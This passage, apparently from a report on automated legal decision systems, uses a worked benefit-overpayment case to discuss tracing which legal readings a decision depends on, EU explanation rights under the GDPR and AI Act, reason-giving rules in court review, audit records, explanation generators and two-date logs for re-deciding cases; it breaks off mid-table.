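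The ranking does not change the labels, so even after the official accepts "paid", the label for "no debt exists" is still {spread}. The claimant can therefore see which reading an appeal would have to establish. An official can use the argumentation framework to reach a decision, and someone reviewing that decision can use the labels to see what it depends on. In Case, evaluations like Dung's belong to the frameworks that use the shared record, not to the record itself.

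### Systems that return "contradictory" or "undecided"

Software that applies coded law may fail to reach any conclusion. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that advises law enforcement agencies on whether they may process or share data under European rules. A user describes the situation in a form. For each article of the law, one coded rule tests whether the article applies and another tests whether the situation satisfies it.

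A satisfied rule can require an action, permit it, prohibit it or make it optional. The system combines these results, so if one rule requires an action and another permits it, for example, the action is required. The answer is "contradictory" if one satisfied rule prohibits what another permits or requires, or if one requires what another makes optional. In that case, the system shows the user the conflicting rules and asks which should prevail. It adds the user's answer as a temporary rule and refers it to an expert for approval.

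Bouche-Pillon and colleagues expect most contradictions to come from badly coded rules or missing exceptions. A "contradictory" result therefore shows the user which two pieces of code clash, but not whether the law itself is inconsistent. The user is also the wrong person to resolve the clash, because an officer who wants to share a file has an interest in the outcome and usually has no authority to rank legal provisions. The agency should record the officer's answer under the officer's name and wait for the expert before acting on it.

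"Undecided" means that at least one article applies but the situation satisfies none of the rules. The paper sometimes also uses the word for contradictory results, which a user interface should avoid. The system finds the unmet conditions and asks the user about them, and this list is more useful than the verdict. A simple version stops at the first unmet condition in each rule, so the user may supply one fact and then be asked for another. A better version continues past each unmet condition and asks about all of them at once. If the user has nothing to add, the case stays undecided, which does not mean that the action is lawful or unlawful.

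A definite answer can hide the same lack of information. Under Article 10 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, agencies may process sensitive data, such as health records, only where strictly necessary, with safeguards, and on one of three grounds. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues code this as a general prohibition with an exception. If a user forgets to state that the processing is necessary, the exception fails. The published algorithm would then return "prohibition" without asking about the missing fact.

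As with conflicts in Catala, neither answer reliably indicates a dispute about interpretation, because the agency may have coded only one reading. If the agency in the benefit case coded all three readings as equal rules, the system might report a contradiction, but the claimant would learn less from this than from the labels, which show that two readings lead to a debt and one does not. The system has also had only proof-of-concept tests so far.

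### Sorting a caseload

An agency can use the same analysis to see which of its decisions are legally safe. It first has to specify the outcome it cares about, because a decision may be safe in one respect but not in another. In the main benefit case, whether a debt exists depends only on how wages count, but the amount also depends on netting.

The agency then calculates the outcome under every consistent combination of recorded readings. The two questions in the benefit case give six combinations. Here they are applied to the claimant and three others:

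- A salaried worker earns and receives 1,400 in each fortnight, with a separate payslip for each. The agency paid a benefit of 200 each time, although 175 was due.
- A part-time worker earns and receives 700 in each fortnight, also with separate payslips. The agency paid 600 and then 450, although 525 was due each time.
- A new claimant has the same wage, shifts and payslip as the original claimant, but drew the benefit only in the second fortnight. The agency paid the full 800.

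| Person | Debt if netted: spread / worked / paid | Debt if separate: spread / worked / paid | What the amount depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original claimant | 0 / 25 / 25 | 0 / 325 / 325 | Both questions |
| Salaried worker | 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 50 | Neither question |
| Part-time worker | 0 / 0 / 0 | 75 / 75 / 75 | Netting |
| New claimant | 275 / 0 / 625 | 275 / 0 / 625 | How wages count |

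The salaried worker's debt holds under every recorded reading, so the agency can pursue it without waiting for a court to settle either question. The part-time worker's debt depends only on netting, so a ruling about when wages count would not affect it. The new claimant has only one fortnight, so there is nothing to net.

A question is irrelevant to a case only if changing its answer never alters the outcome, whatever the answers to the other questions. Changing one reading at a time from the agency's current position is not enough to establish this. If the agency had adopted "spread" and "netted" for the original claimant, switching from "netted" to "separate" would leave the debt at zero, and netting would appear irrelevant. But netting does affect the outcome if wages count when worked or when paid.

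For two questions, running all six combinations is simpler than maintaining labels. A computer can still run every combination for ten such questions if the formula is simple. Labels become more useful as the number of questions grows or when each run is slow. Unlike a list of results, they also show why an outcome depends on a reading.

Some cases will not fit any of these groups because the record lacks a fact needed to apply one of the readings, such as the dates of shifts. The agency should list these cases separately, since counting a failed calculation as agreement would suggest, without evidence, that the outcome is the same under every reading. It should also record when it sorted the cases and which readings it used. Bae's comparison of two readings of the Korean addendum shows that real records can be sorted this way.

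### Where the tracing fails

Labels are reliable only if premises and assumptions are correctly distinguished. If a programmer enters "wages count when paid" as a premise, the program treats it as true in every environment. Because "paid" is no longer optional, the nogood {spread, paid} shrinks to {spread}, and the program rejects every environment that contains the claimant's reading. The label for "no debt exists" becomes empty. With the "choose" statement for netting, "a debt exists" then holds without any assumptions. The output would look like proof that the claimant has no case, but the result would be due only to how the programmer entered one line.

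An entry such as "earnings, first fortnight: 0" in the shared record would have a similar effect. The safest precaution is to attach an assumption to every coded legal rule, including those that nobody disputes. De Kleer recommends this for any justification that someone might later withdraw, because removing a justification directly can force the program to recalculate every label. The assumption for an undisputed rule adds one name to each label that relies on it, and lets a reviewer see that the result depends on a rule as well as on facts.

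The method also cannot account for a reading that nobody has recorded. Reiter and de Kleer point out that the supports a system finds depend on what it has been told. The three recorded readings of the benefit statute all concern when wages count. Suppose an advocate argues that "earnings" means pay after tax, and that the salaried worker takes home 1,100 of each 1,400. The benefit due would then be 325 a fortnight instead of 175. The agency paid 200 a fortnight, so it would owe the worker 250 over the two fortnights, whereas under the recorded readings the worker owes the agency 50. The worker's debt was the only one in the table that held under every recorded reading. An agency should therefore describe such decisions as stable under the listed readings, and check them again when it adds a reading.

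De Kleer's method needs a justification for each step, and a learned model does not supply any. In the earlier example of the refused loan, a program can trace the refusal to the coded threshold and to the assumption that the model's estimate of the default risk is reliable, but it cannot trace how the model reached that estimate. SHAP values do not show which assumptions led to the estimate either. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues chose coded rules partly because most machine-learning approaches lack explanations.

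A lender can test by experiment whether a decision depends on an assumption. Suppose its staff disagree about whether a borrower has defaulted after 30 days without payment or only after 90. The lender can train one model on each definition and run the same applicant through both. If one model leads to a refusal and the other to an approval, the decision may depend on the definition. But training often involves random choices, so two models trained on the same definition can also produce different results for an applicant near the threshold. The lender therefore needs to train several models on each definition and check whether the results differ more between definitions than within them. Even then, the experiment tests only the assumption the lender thought to vary.

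## Explaining one decision to a claimant, a court and an auditor

Once an agency knows which readings its decision depends on, it has to explain the decision to people who need different things from the record. A claimant has to decide whether to object and what to argue. A court tests the agency's reasons, and an auditor looks for faults that may affect thousands of cases. Williams and colleagues distinguish information that an operator supplies without being asked ("push") from information that people have to seek out ("pull"). An agency pushes a notice to every claimant. Claimants, courts and auditors pull everything else from the record, so the record must already contain what they need when they ask.

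### What a claimant can demand under European law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A benefits agency would normally rely on an authorising law, which must set out its own safeguards. Under all three exceptions, Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

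For years scholars disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2016 that the GDPR would in effect create one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*, that the GDPR mentions explaining a decision only in recital 71, an introductory statement that helps to interpret the law but is not binding. They read Article 15 as entitling people to a general description of how a system works, but not to an account of what it did in their case. Selbst and Powles answered the same year that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people to use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

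The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first dealt with a different gap in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. If so, the applicant could not have found out from either of them how the score was calculated, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the bank did not know the method. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply when an official signs whatever debt a program calculates, although the case concerned two separate organisations.

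The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that *SCHUFA* did not determine how much the person can find out. That question came up in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found her not creditworthy. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, the company said it had given certain data "equal weighting" and supplied a score showing very good credit, which did not match the refusal.

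An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed that the company disclose the data it used, the formula, the value assigned to the claimant for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the answer.

The CJEU instead held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a particular result. Its main argument, similar to that of Selbst and Powles, was that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. Providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy the duty to explain, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Austrian court could find it enough for the company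 to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. But if the actual assessment differed from the one the company had described to her, the company also had to explain the difference.

A company cannot refuse access simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the information it claims is secret to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret.

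The case concerned a credit score, so the CJEU did not have to decide whether "principles" include a reading of a statute. In the benefit case, an agency would have a weak argument that Article 15 concerns the use of personal data and not the interpretation of law. The payment date, the shift dates and the pay period are all the claimant's personal data, and the agency's reading determines which of them the program uses. According to the judgment, the person must be able to understand which data the organisation used, and an agency that tells the claimant it used the payment date has almost stated its reading.

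The CJEU suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result, but that would not be enough here. The agency could truthfully write that the claimant would owe nothing if the wage had been 1,350 instead of 1,400, which is true whether wages count when paid or when worked. It could add that an earlier payment date would not have changed the debt, because if the employer had paid in the first fortnight, the two amounts due would have swapped places and the debt would still have been 25. A claimant who read this might conclude that payment dates do not matter, although the program relies on them. Both statements change only the facts and keep the disputed reading fixed. The claimant also needs to know how a different reading would change the result. If the wage were spread over the pay period, the agency would owe 50.

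The agency can assemble such an explanation from the layered record, taking the facts the program used from the shared record, the adopted reading from its dated entry, and the result under any rival reading from the stored tests. It should write the explanation from the adopted reading even if another is easier to defend, because its duty is to explain what it actually applied.

European law on this point may change, because the European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital legislation. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objects that the proposal turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that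 an early compromise text among member states appeared to drop the change to Article 22. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that they were heading into talks with the other EU institutions. The GDPR amendments were still only proposed, so an agency answering a request has to follow the existing articles.

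### The AI Act in December 2026

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include systems that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

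Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. After *Dun & Bradstreet*, it matters most for decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output, since these may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 probably would not cover the program in the benefit case, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs, and its recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people.

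It is unclear when people can start using this right. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the Act. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), explains that the rules for classifying high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of their providers and users will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. But the postponement does not cover Article 86, which is in a different chapter. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that provisions without dates of their own still apply from 2 August 2026.

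The result can be read in at least two ways. Someone refused credit in December 2026 could argue that Article 86 is in force and that Annex III already lists credit scoring. The lender could reply that a system is "high-risk" only under the classification rules, which do not apply yet, so the right does not yet cover any system. If its system was in use before the postponed date, the lender could also cite the amended Article 111, under which the Act applies to such high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

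| Duty in EU law | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Explain a solely automated decision on request (GDPR, Article 15) | In force |
| Allow human intervention and objections (GDPR, Article 22) | In force for decisions based on contract or consent; an authorising law must set its own safeguards |
| Explain the role of a high-risk AI system (AI Act, Article 86) | Formally applicable since 2 August 2026, but it is arguable whether any system yet counts as high-risk |
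| Keep logs of a high-risk AI system (AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Not yet; from 2 December 2027 for new Annex III systems |

An agency that is unsure about Article 86 would be sensible to answer requests anyway, because producing an explanation from a good record takes little work and a refusal could turn out to be unlawful. The agency should record which reading of the Act it followed, as it would for the benefit statute.

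### Reasons a court will accept

In the United States, a court reviewing an agency's decision generally considers only the reasons the agency gave at the time. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). Managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares during its reorganisation. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, refused to let them exchange those shares for shares in the new company on the same terms as other investors. It found no fraud but based its refusal on principles that courts had developed for people in positions of trust.

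The Supreme Court held that those principles did not support the refusal. The Commission's lawyers also offered a better argument, based on the Commission's experience and the purposes of the statute it administered. The Court would not uphold the order on that ground because the Commission had not relied on it when it made the order. The Court sent the case back, and the Commission reached the same result, this time with reasons based on the statute. The Court upheld the new order in 1947.

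The agency therefore got its way in the end, but the rule still matters because the body with legal authority has to adopt the new reason openly, in a decision that people can challenge, instead of leaving its lawyers to supply one. The Supreme Court applied the rule in 2020 in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*, a case about ending a programme that protected some young immigrants from deportation. The government could explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision with new reasons, but it could not defend the old decision with reasons that appeared only in a later memorandum.

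The leading English counterpart is *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1995. A family had left Greece, where they said relatives had harassed them, and applied to the council as homeless. The council wrote to them that they had become homeless intentionally, because it was not satisfied that the harassment had happened. When they went to court, the responsible officer said in written evidence that even if the harassment had happened, the family could reasonably have stayed in their home. The Court of Appeal refused to let the council substitute this new reason and quashed the decision. An authority can use later evidence to clarify its reasons and, exceptionally, to correct or add to them, but courts are cautious about evidence that contradicts the original letter.

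The English principle is limited in scope because English common law has no general duty to give reasons. But many statutes impose one, as the housing statute did in *Ermakov*, and courts sometimes require reasons as a matter of fairness.

In the benefit case, suppose the agency counted wages when they were paid but argues in court that they count when the work was done, because a tribunal has already accepted that reading. The debt is 25 either way. Under *Chenery*, the agency would normally have to make a new decision before it could rely on the new reading. But American courts may decline to send a case back if the law would have compelled the same result, since a new decision would be pointless. A judge who concluded that the statute requires wages to count when the work was done might uphold the debt of 25. The rule therefore protects people most where an agency has discretion, and less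 where the only question is what a statute means.

It also protects them less in tribunals that can remake a decision. In Australia and Britain, most benefit appeals go first to such tribunals, which find the facts and apply the law for themselves. A tribunal can confirm the 25 for its own reasons. Claimants still need the agency's actual reason to know which argument they have to answer.

For a court, the agency should produce the entry for the adopted reading as it stood on day 35, the facts the program used, the program version and the letter sent to the claimant. Anything the agency added later should carry its own date, so that a judge can tell whether it clarifies the earlier material or replaces it. In an English judicial review, the agency also has a duty of candour, which requires it to disclose relevant material even if this hurts its case. It would therefore need to include the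 tribunal decision that rejected its reading in the bundle, although that decision makes no difference to the amount.

If the record shows that nobody at the agency chose an interpretation of the law, the court may find that the agency failed to consider the question. That is better than letting the agency claim it deliberated when it did not.

### Records for an auditor

An auditor may be a data protection authority, a public audit office or a team inside the agency. Auditors care less about whether one claimant owes 25 than about whether the agency's program, policy and letters are consistent across all its cases.

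Legal logging duties are patchy. Under a postponed part of the AI Act, high-risk systems will have to record events automatically, and their providers and the organisations using them will have to keep the logs for at least six months. The GDPR already requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, but does not specify a log of each decision. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive is stricter for the police and similar bodies, which must log when someone collects, changes, consults or discloses data in their automated systems.

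Six months is a short time to keep records of a benefit debt, given that the average debt affected by Australia's income-spreading error was 19 years old. The agency should keep the record of a decision for as long as anyone can enforce or challenge the debt. Even a complete log of events may not be useful if it shows that a program ran on day 35 and returned 25, but not which reading the program applied or who approved that reading.

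In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Cobbe, Lee and Singh argue that accountability requires records of the whole process around a decision, including what people did. An explanation of a model covers only part of that process. They take this approach from administrative law, in which a court reviews how an official reached a decision as well as the result. They divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and ask what records a reviewer would need from each stage.

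| Stage | What the benefits agency should be able to show |
|---|---|
| Commissioning | Who asked for the program, what legal advice they had, and who approved the method of counting wages |
| Building | How programmers turned the policy manual into code, which tests they ran, and which questions they left open |
| Decision-making | The facts used, the program version, the adopted reading, and what the official did with the result |
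| Investigation | Objections, appeals and their outcomes, sorted by the reading in dispute |

Cobbe, Lee and Singh write mainly about machine learning, but their approach fits coded rules just as well. The last row would have mattered in Robodebt, where the government continued averaging despite many tribunal decisions against it. A claimant who won an appeal could not see the other appeals, but an auditor with a count of losses under each reading of the law could have seen the pattern.

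Publishing the source code would not replace these records. Williams and colleagues cite Kroll and others, who argue that disclosing code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. In the benefit case, the code would show that it selects wages using the payment date, but not whether anyone with legal authority had approved that choice.

More records also mean more personal data, and even one claimant's shift log can be sensitive. An auditor who wants to know whether the program follows the policy manual can often use a sample of cases or invented ones. If the auditor needs protected material, the agency can follow the model in *Dun & Bradstreet* and give it to an authority that can decide what others may see.

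### Generating explanations from records

Two research projects have shown how software can write explanations from such records. PLEAD, a British project led by researchers at King's College London and the University of Southampton, uses provenance. *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2021) describes an automated loan service that the researchers built with the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator.

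The software records each step of the loan decision in the W3C's provenance format, as a network of things, activities and the people or organisations responsible for them. For each kind of explanation, the designers write a query and a sentence template. If someone asks which data affected the decision, for example, the query traces the network back from the decision to the data, and the template turns the result into a sentence. Different audiences can receive different explanations from the same record.

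In a later paper, *Explainability-by-Design* (2022), the team applied the method to two scenarios and measured how long the explanations took to develop. A sentence could take as little as two hours. This suggests that a modest set of explanations is practical for an organisation to develop, but developers' time doesn't show whether applicants understood the sentences or could use them to contest a decision.

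*Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain* (Zuurmond, Borg and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for explaining decisions that uses ALEF, the Dutch tax authority's tool for turning rules written in RegelSpraak into working software. The method converts the rules and variables into a graph database, which stores items and the links between them, and adds the values from a particular case. A user then picks a question from a list, and the answer can be text, a table or a diagram.

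The case study concerns interest on late tax. If a taxpayer asks why they have to pay it, support staff can call up the rule, a link to the law, the conditions that were met, and a diagram leading from the input to the decision. The people who write the rules can also check, for example, whether the program uses every variable and can produce every output. If the program cannot calculate the start date of the interest period, the system shows which link is missing.

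Five of the method's question types concern a single decision. Applied to the benefit case, they might give these answers:

| Question | Answer from a program that counts wages when paid |
|---|---|
| What did the system decide? | The claimant owes 25, based on a wage of 1,400, its payment date and two benefit payments of 500 |
| Why? | The employer paid the wage in the second fortnight, so 800 and 175 were due |
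| What if the wage had been 1,300? | 800 and 225 would have been due, and the agency would owe 25 |
| How could the debt have been zero? | With a wage of 1,350 |
| Why does the agency not owe 50? | No rule in the program leads to that result |

The last answer is accurate but useless to someone who thinks the program has the wrong rule. The method can explain a decision only in terms of the rules it contains. To answer properly, the agency would also have to load the claimant's reading of the law and add a question type such as "what if the law meant something else?" The graph makes this fairly easy, since Zuurmond and colleagues let the person writing a rule attach its source.

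The case study shows which questions the system can answer, but it did not measure whether staff explained decisions better or taxpayers understood them better. Like PLEAD, the method shows that software can produce explanations from records. An agency would have to test on its own claimants whether those explanations help people contest decisions.

### When a tool presents contested law as settled

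An explanation generator that stores only one interpretation of the law will present it as the law itself. Critics have said this of Check Employment Status for Tax, an online tool that HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, launched in 2017. Users answer questions about a working arrangement, and the tool classifies the worker as employed or self-employed for tax, or returns no determination. Businesses use it to decide whether to deduct tax when paying contractors who work through their own companies. HMRC promises to stand by the result if the answers are accurate.

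No British statute lists all the conditions for being an employee. Tribunals weigh factors from case law, including how much control the client has and whether the worker may send a substitute. One requirement is mutuality of obligation, which roughly means that one side must be obliged to work and the other to pay for it. HMRC thought this exists whenever someone has agreed to work for pay, so the tool had no question about it at launch. Many tax advisers thought the case law required more.

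The dispute reached the courts in a case about part-time football referees. A tribunal in 2018 and an appeal tribunal in 2020 found too little mutuality in the contracts for individual matches, partly because either side could withdraw before the match without penalty. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2021. In *HMRC v Professional Game Match Officials Ltd* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the contracts met the minimum requirement for mutuality. It also held that this was only a starting point, and sent the case back to a tribunal to weigh all the circumstances.

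HMRC's reading of mutuality largely prevailed in the end. But for seven years the tool gave firm answers that depended on a point tribunals and courts disagreed about, and users could not tell this from the answers. A contractor classed as an employee could have studied every question without finding one about mutuality.

HMRC's usage figures since a redesign in late 2019 show that the tool reaches no conclusion in about a fifth of cases. This is appropriate, because some arrangements are unclear. An "unable to determine" result means that it is uncertain how the tool's factors apply to the worker. It does not show whether people dispute what the factors are, and such disputes affect the tool's definite answers too.

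The National Audit Office reported in 2022 that central government bodies had paid or expected to pay £263 million for getting the status rules wrong. Not all of this was due to the tool, since some bodies answered its questions badly or had poor procedures. Still, a public body that uses HMRC's own tool may reasonably expect to be safe, and HMRC's promise does not help if HMRC later disputes the body's answers.

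*Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), by Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, examines a similar tool in the United States, the tax authority's Interactive Tax Assistant, which answers questions such as whether someone can deduct a medical expense. Blank and Osofsky use the term "simplexity" for the government's practice of presenting complex law as simple without simplifying the law itself. The simplified answer may favour the taxpayer or the government. Well-advised taxpayers can check it against the law, while others are likely to accept it. Unlike HMRC, the American tax authority does not generally regard itself as bound by the tool's answers, so someone who relies on a wrong answer may still owe the tax.

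Blank and Osofsky do not want agencies to abandon these tools, because most people cannot afford advice and would otherwise have no help. Their later work for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, led to recommendations in 2022, including that agencies tell users about a tool's limits, link to the underlying law, and let users keep a dated record of the exchange. Their evidence comes from comparing tools with the law and interviewing officials. It shows how a tool can mislead people but does not measure how many have been misled.

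A dated record would also have helped contractors in Britain, but it would still contain only the tool's answer. A designer who keeps the readings in a separate layer can also mark each answer that depends on a contested reading. In the benefit case, the salaried worker who owes 50 under every recorded reading could receive a plain answer, while the claimant who owes 25 under two readings and nothing under the third should receive a warning.

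### Whether to mention a rejected reading

The case for mentioning rejected readings in a notice is that people cannot contest a choice they do not know about. A claimant who reads only that "your earnings in the second fortnight were 1,400" will check the payslip, see that the figure is correct and give up. The reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet* supports disclosing the rejected readings, since the explanation is meant to let people challenge the decision.

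There are good arguments against showing claimants the alternatives. Most claimants want to know what they owe and why, and a page of alternatives may leave them less sure of both. Some may think they can choose a method. Others may take the alternatives as a sign that the agency is unsure, and file appeals that have no prospect of success. The CJEU also requires explanations to be concise.

The greater danger is that a list of readings will obscure the actual reason for the decision. An agency that writes "wages count when paid or, in any event, when worked" has given itself a second ground to rely on if the first fails. It may record both grounds if it considered both on day 35, because a decision can have more than one reason. But if it thought of the second only after an objection, presenting them together is what *Chenery* and *Ermakov* are meant to prevent.

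A reasonable compromise is for the notice to mention a rejected reading only if an identifiable source has argued for it and it would change the outcome for this person. The notice should first state the method the agency used, as the reason for the decision, and then separately describe the alternative as one the agency did not use. In the benefit case, the notice would mention the reading that spreads the wage and omit the one that counts it when worked, because that one gives the same debt. The claimant can request the full record, which contains both readings.

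A drawback of this rule is that the claimant will not learn from the notice that a tribunal has rejected the agency's reading in another case, which an adviser would want to know. A link to the full record only partly solves this, because many people will not follow the link. An agency with many such rulings against it should mention them even when the amount is the same.

If a rejected reading would increase the debt, the claimant needs a warning before appealing. If netting were also in dispute, a claimant who appealed over the 25 and lost on both questions could end up owing 325.

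An agency can test the compromise by randomly assigning volunteers to read the notice either with or without the rejected reading. It would then ask both groups which date the agency used to count the wage, and what someone who disagreed could argue. If the longer version improves answers to the second question but worsens answers to the first, its wording obscures the reason for the decision and needs another draft.

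### A notice and the matching auditor's entry

The agency sends the following notice on day 45, in reply to the claimant's letter of day 40. The notice explains the decision of day 35 and does not replace it. Its first three paragraphs should already have been in the letter of day 35.

> **Why we say you owe 25.** On day 35 we decided that you owe us 25. We paid you 1,000 over two fortnights, 500 in each, but we should have paid you 975. The law reduces your benefit if you earn more than 150 in a fortnight, but it does not specify which fortnight a wage belongs to. We counted your wage of 1,400 in the fortnight when your employer paid it. On that basis, 800 was due for days 1 to 14 and 175 for days 15 to 28. We paid you the wrong amounts because our program used earnings of 750 for each fortnight. We have not yet established where that figure came from. In your letter you argue that the wage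 should be spread over the pay period on your payslip. If that method is correct, you owe us nothing and we owe you 50. No court has decided this question. You can appeal to the tribunal within 30 days of this letter. You do not need new evidence about your wage, and you can argue that our method is wrong. You can also ask us for the full record, which lists other methods and any rulings on them. The director of debt decisions is responsible for this decision.

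The notice uses no technical terms for the layers, but each paragraph draws on a different part of the record. The amounts and dates come from the shared record, and the counting method comes from the entry for the adopted reading. The notice leaves the 750 unexplained because the agency and the claimant have different causal models and neither has a log of the official's entry. The agency should not fill that gap with its own version just to make the notice tidier.

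The auditor's entry contains the same decision in more detail.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Debt of 25, issued on day 35 by the director of debt decisions |
| Facts used | Wage of 1,400; payment date in the second fortnight; benefit payments of 500 and 500 |
| Facts held but not used | Shifts on days 8 to 14; pay period of days 8 to 21 |
| Adopted reading | "Counted when paid", from policy manual version 4; recorded on day 35 |
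| Other legal assumption | The agency may offset one fortnight against the other ("netted"); nobody disputes this |
| Program | earnings_paid, version 3; a rerun on day 44 gave 800 and 175 |
| Check of the reading | Moving the payment date to the first fortnight changed the result to 175 and 800, as expected |
| Rival readings | "Counted when worked", from a tribunal: 175 and 800, debt of 25. "Spread evenly", from the claimant: 525 and 525, agency owes 50 |
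| What the result depends on | Debt of 25: {paid, netted} or {worked, netted}. No debt: {spread} |
| Cause of the payments of 500 | The program used 750 for each fortnight; the origin of that figure is disputed, and no log exists |
| Notice | Sent on day 45; exact text stored; gives "counted when paid" as the reason |

The agency should keep this entry unchanged if a court later adopts another reading, and record any new decision separately.

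With both documents, an auditor can check for an error that doesn't change the total. If the rerun had given 175 and 800, the program would have been counting wages when the work was done, and the notice would have given a false reason for the same debt. An auditor can automate this check for every notice the agency has sent by rerunning each case and comparing the amount for each fortnight with the amount in the notice.

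## Deciding cases again when a court or legislature changes the reading

Suppose the agency accepts the claimant's argument. On day 60 the director of debt decisions adopts the "spread evenly" reading, cancels the debt of 25 and pays the claimant 50. On day 400 the country's highest court rules, in another person's case, that wages count when worked. The claimant has now received 1,050 but was due only 975, so the ruling has created an overpayment of 75.

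Anyone who reviews this case after the ruling has to answer two questions separately. The first is what the statute required for days 1 to 28, and the answer is now 975. The second is whether the decision made on day 60 was sound, given what the agency knew at the time. If the database overwrites old entries, the reviewer can answer only the first question.

### Records with two dates

Each entry in a two-date record includes the period it concerns and the date someone recorded it, which database designers call "valid time" and "transaction time". The last column of the table shows the amounts due based on the entries recorded up to that point.

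| Entry | Period it concerns | Date recorded | Due in first and second fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts, pay period and wage of 1,400 | Days 8 to 28 | Day 32 | No reading adopted yet |
| Director applies "counted when paid" | Days 1 to 28 | Day 35 | 800 and 175 |
| Director applies "spread evenly" | Days 1 to 28 | Day 60 | 525 and 525 |
| Highest court holds "counted when worked" | All fortnights under this version of the statute | Day 400 | 175 and 800 |

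A program that uses only the entries recorded by day 60 gets 1,050, so the director made no arithmetical mistake in applying the adopted reading. A program that uses all the entries gets 975. The court's ruling covers days 1 to 28 although it came a year later, because courts in common-law countries normally treat a ruling as stating what the statute already meant. An amendment usually applies only from a later date, in which case it would not affect those fortnights.

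An append-only event log is a convenient way to store such entries. Programs can add entries but cannot change or delete them. To correct a mistake, an official adds an entry that cancels the earlier one, as a bookkeeper does. Software works out the current position by replaying the log in order. The computer should set the recording date so that nobody can backdate an entry.

If the log held only "amount due: 525", replaying it would return 525 under every reading, so the log must also contain the facts. The agency also has to keep old versions of its program working, or it can't reproduce its past decisions.

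### Steps after a ruling

1. Add the ruling to the status of the old reading, with its date, the provision and version it concerns, and the periods it covers. Keep the old reading and its code. Similar words in another statute may need a separate ruling.
2. Find every decision that relied on the old reading, using the labels and the entries for adopted readings. The search should include underpayments and refusals as well as debts, and any other benefit whose amount depended on the result.
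3. Recalculate each case twice under the new reading, first with the facts the agency held when it decided and then with the facts it holds now.
4. List separately the cases in which the record lacks a fact that the new reading needs.
5. Have a named official make a new decision with its own date, and leave the old one unchanged in the log.

The double calculation in step 3 separates the effect of the ruling from the effect of new evidence. In the benefit case the facts have not changed, so both runs give an overpayment of 75. If the employer had meanwhile corrected the wage to 1,300, the second run would give 225 and 800, and the overpayment would be 25. The ruling would then have added 75 to the overpayment, and the correction would have removed 50. This matters when deciding who was at fault, because a claimant may be responsible for a wrong wage but not for the agency's reading.

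### Income apportionment in Australia

Before 7 December 2020, Australian law counted income in the fortnight in which a person "first earned, derived or received" it. Benefit fortnights often did not match employers' pay periods, and many payslips did not show which days someone had worked. In those cases, Centrelink staff used the "spread evenly" reading, which officials call income apportionment. Unlike Robodebt, income apportionment used real payslips.

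One week of work in the High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026) shows the difficulty. On Thursday 14 August 2014, Matthew Chaplin's employer paid him $473.55 for work done between Monday 4 and Sunday 10 August. That week spanned two benefit fortnights, the first of which ended on Wednesday 6 August. Neither the payslip nor Chaplin's memory could establish which days he had worked.

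| Method | Counted in fortnight to 6 August | Counted in fortnight from 7 August |
|---|---|---|
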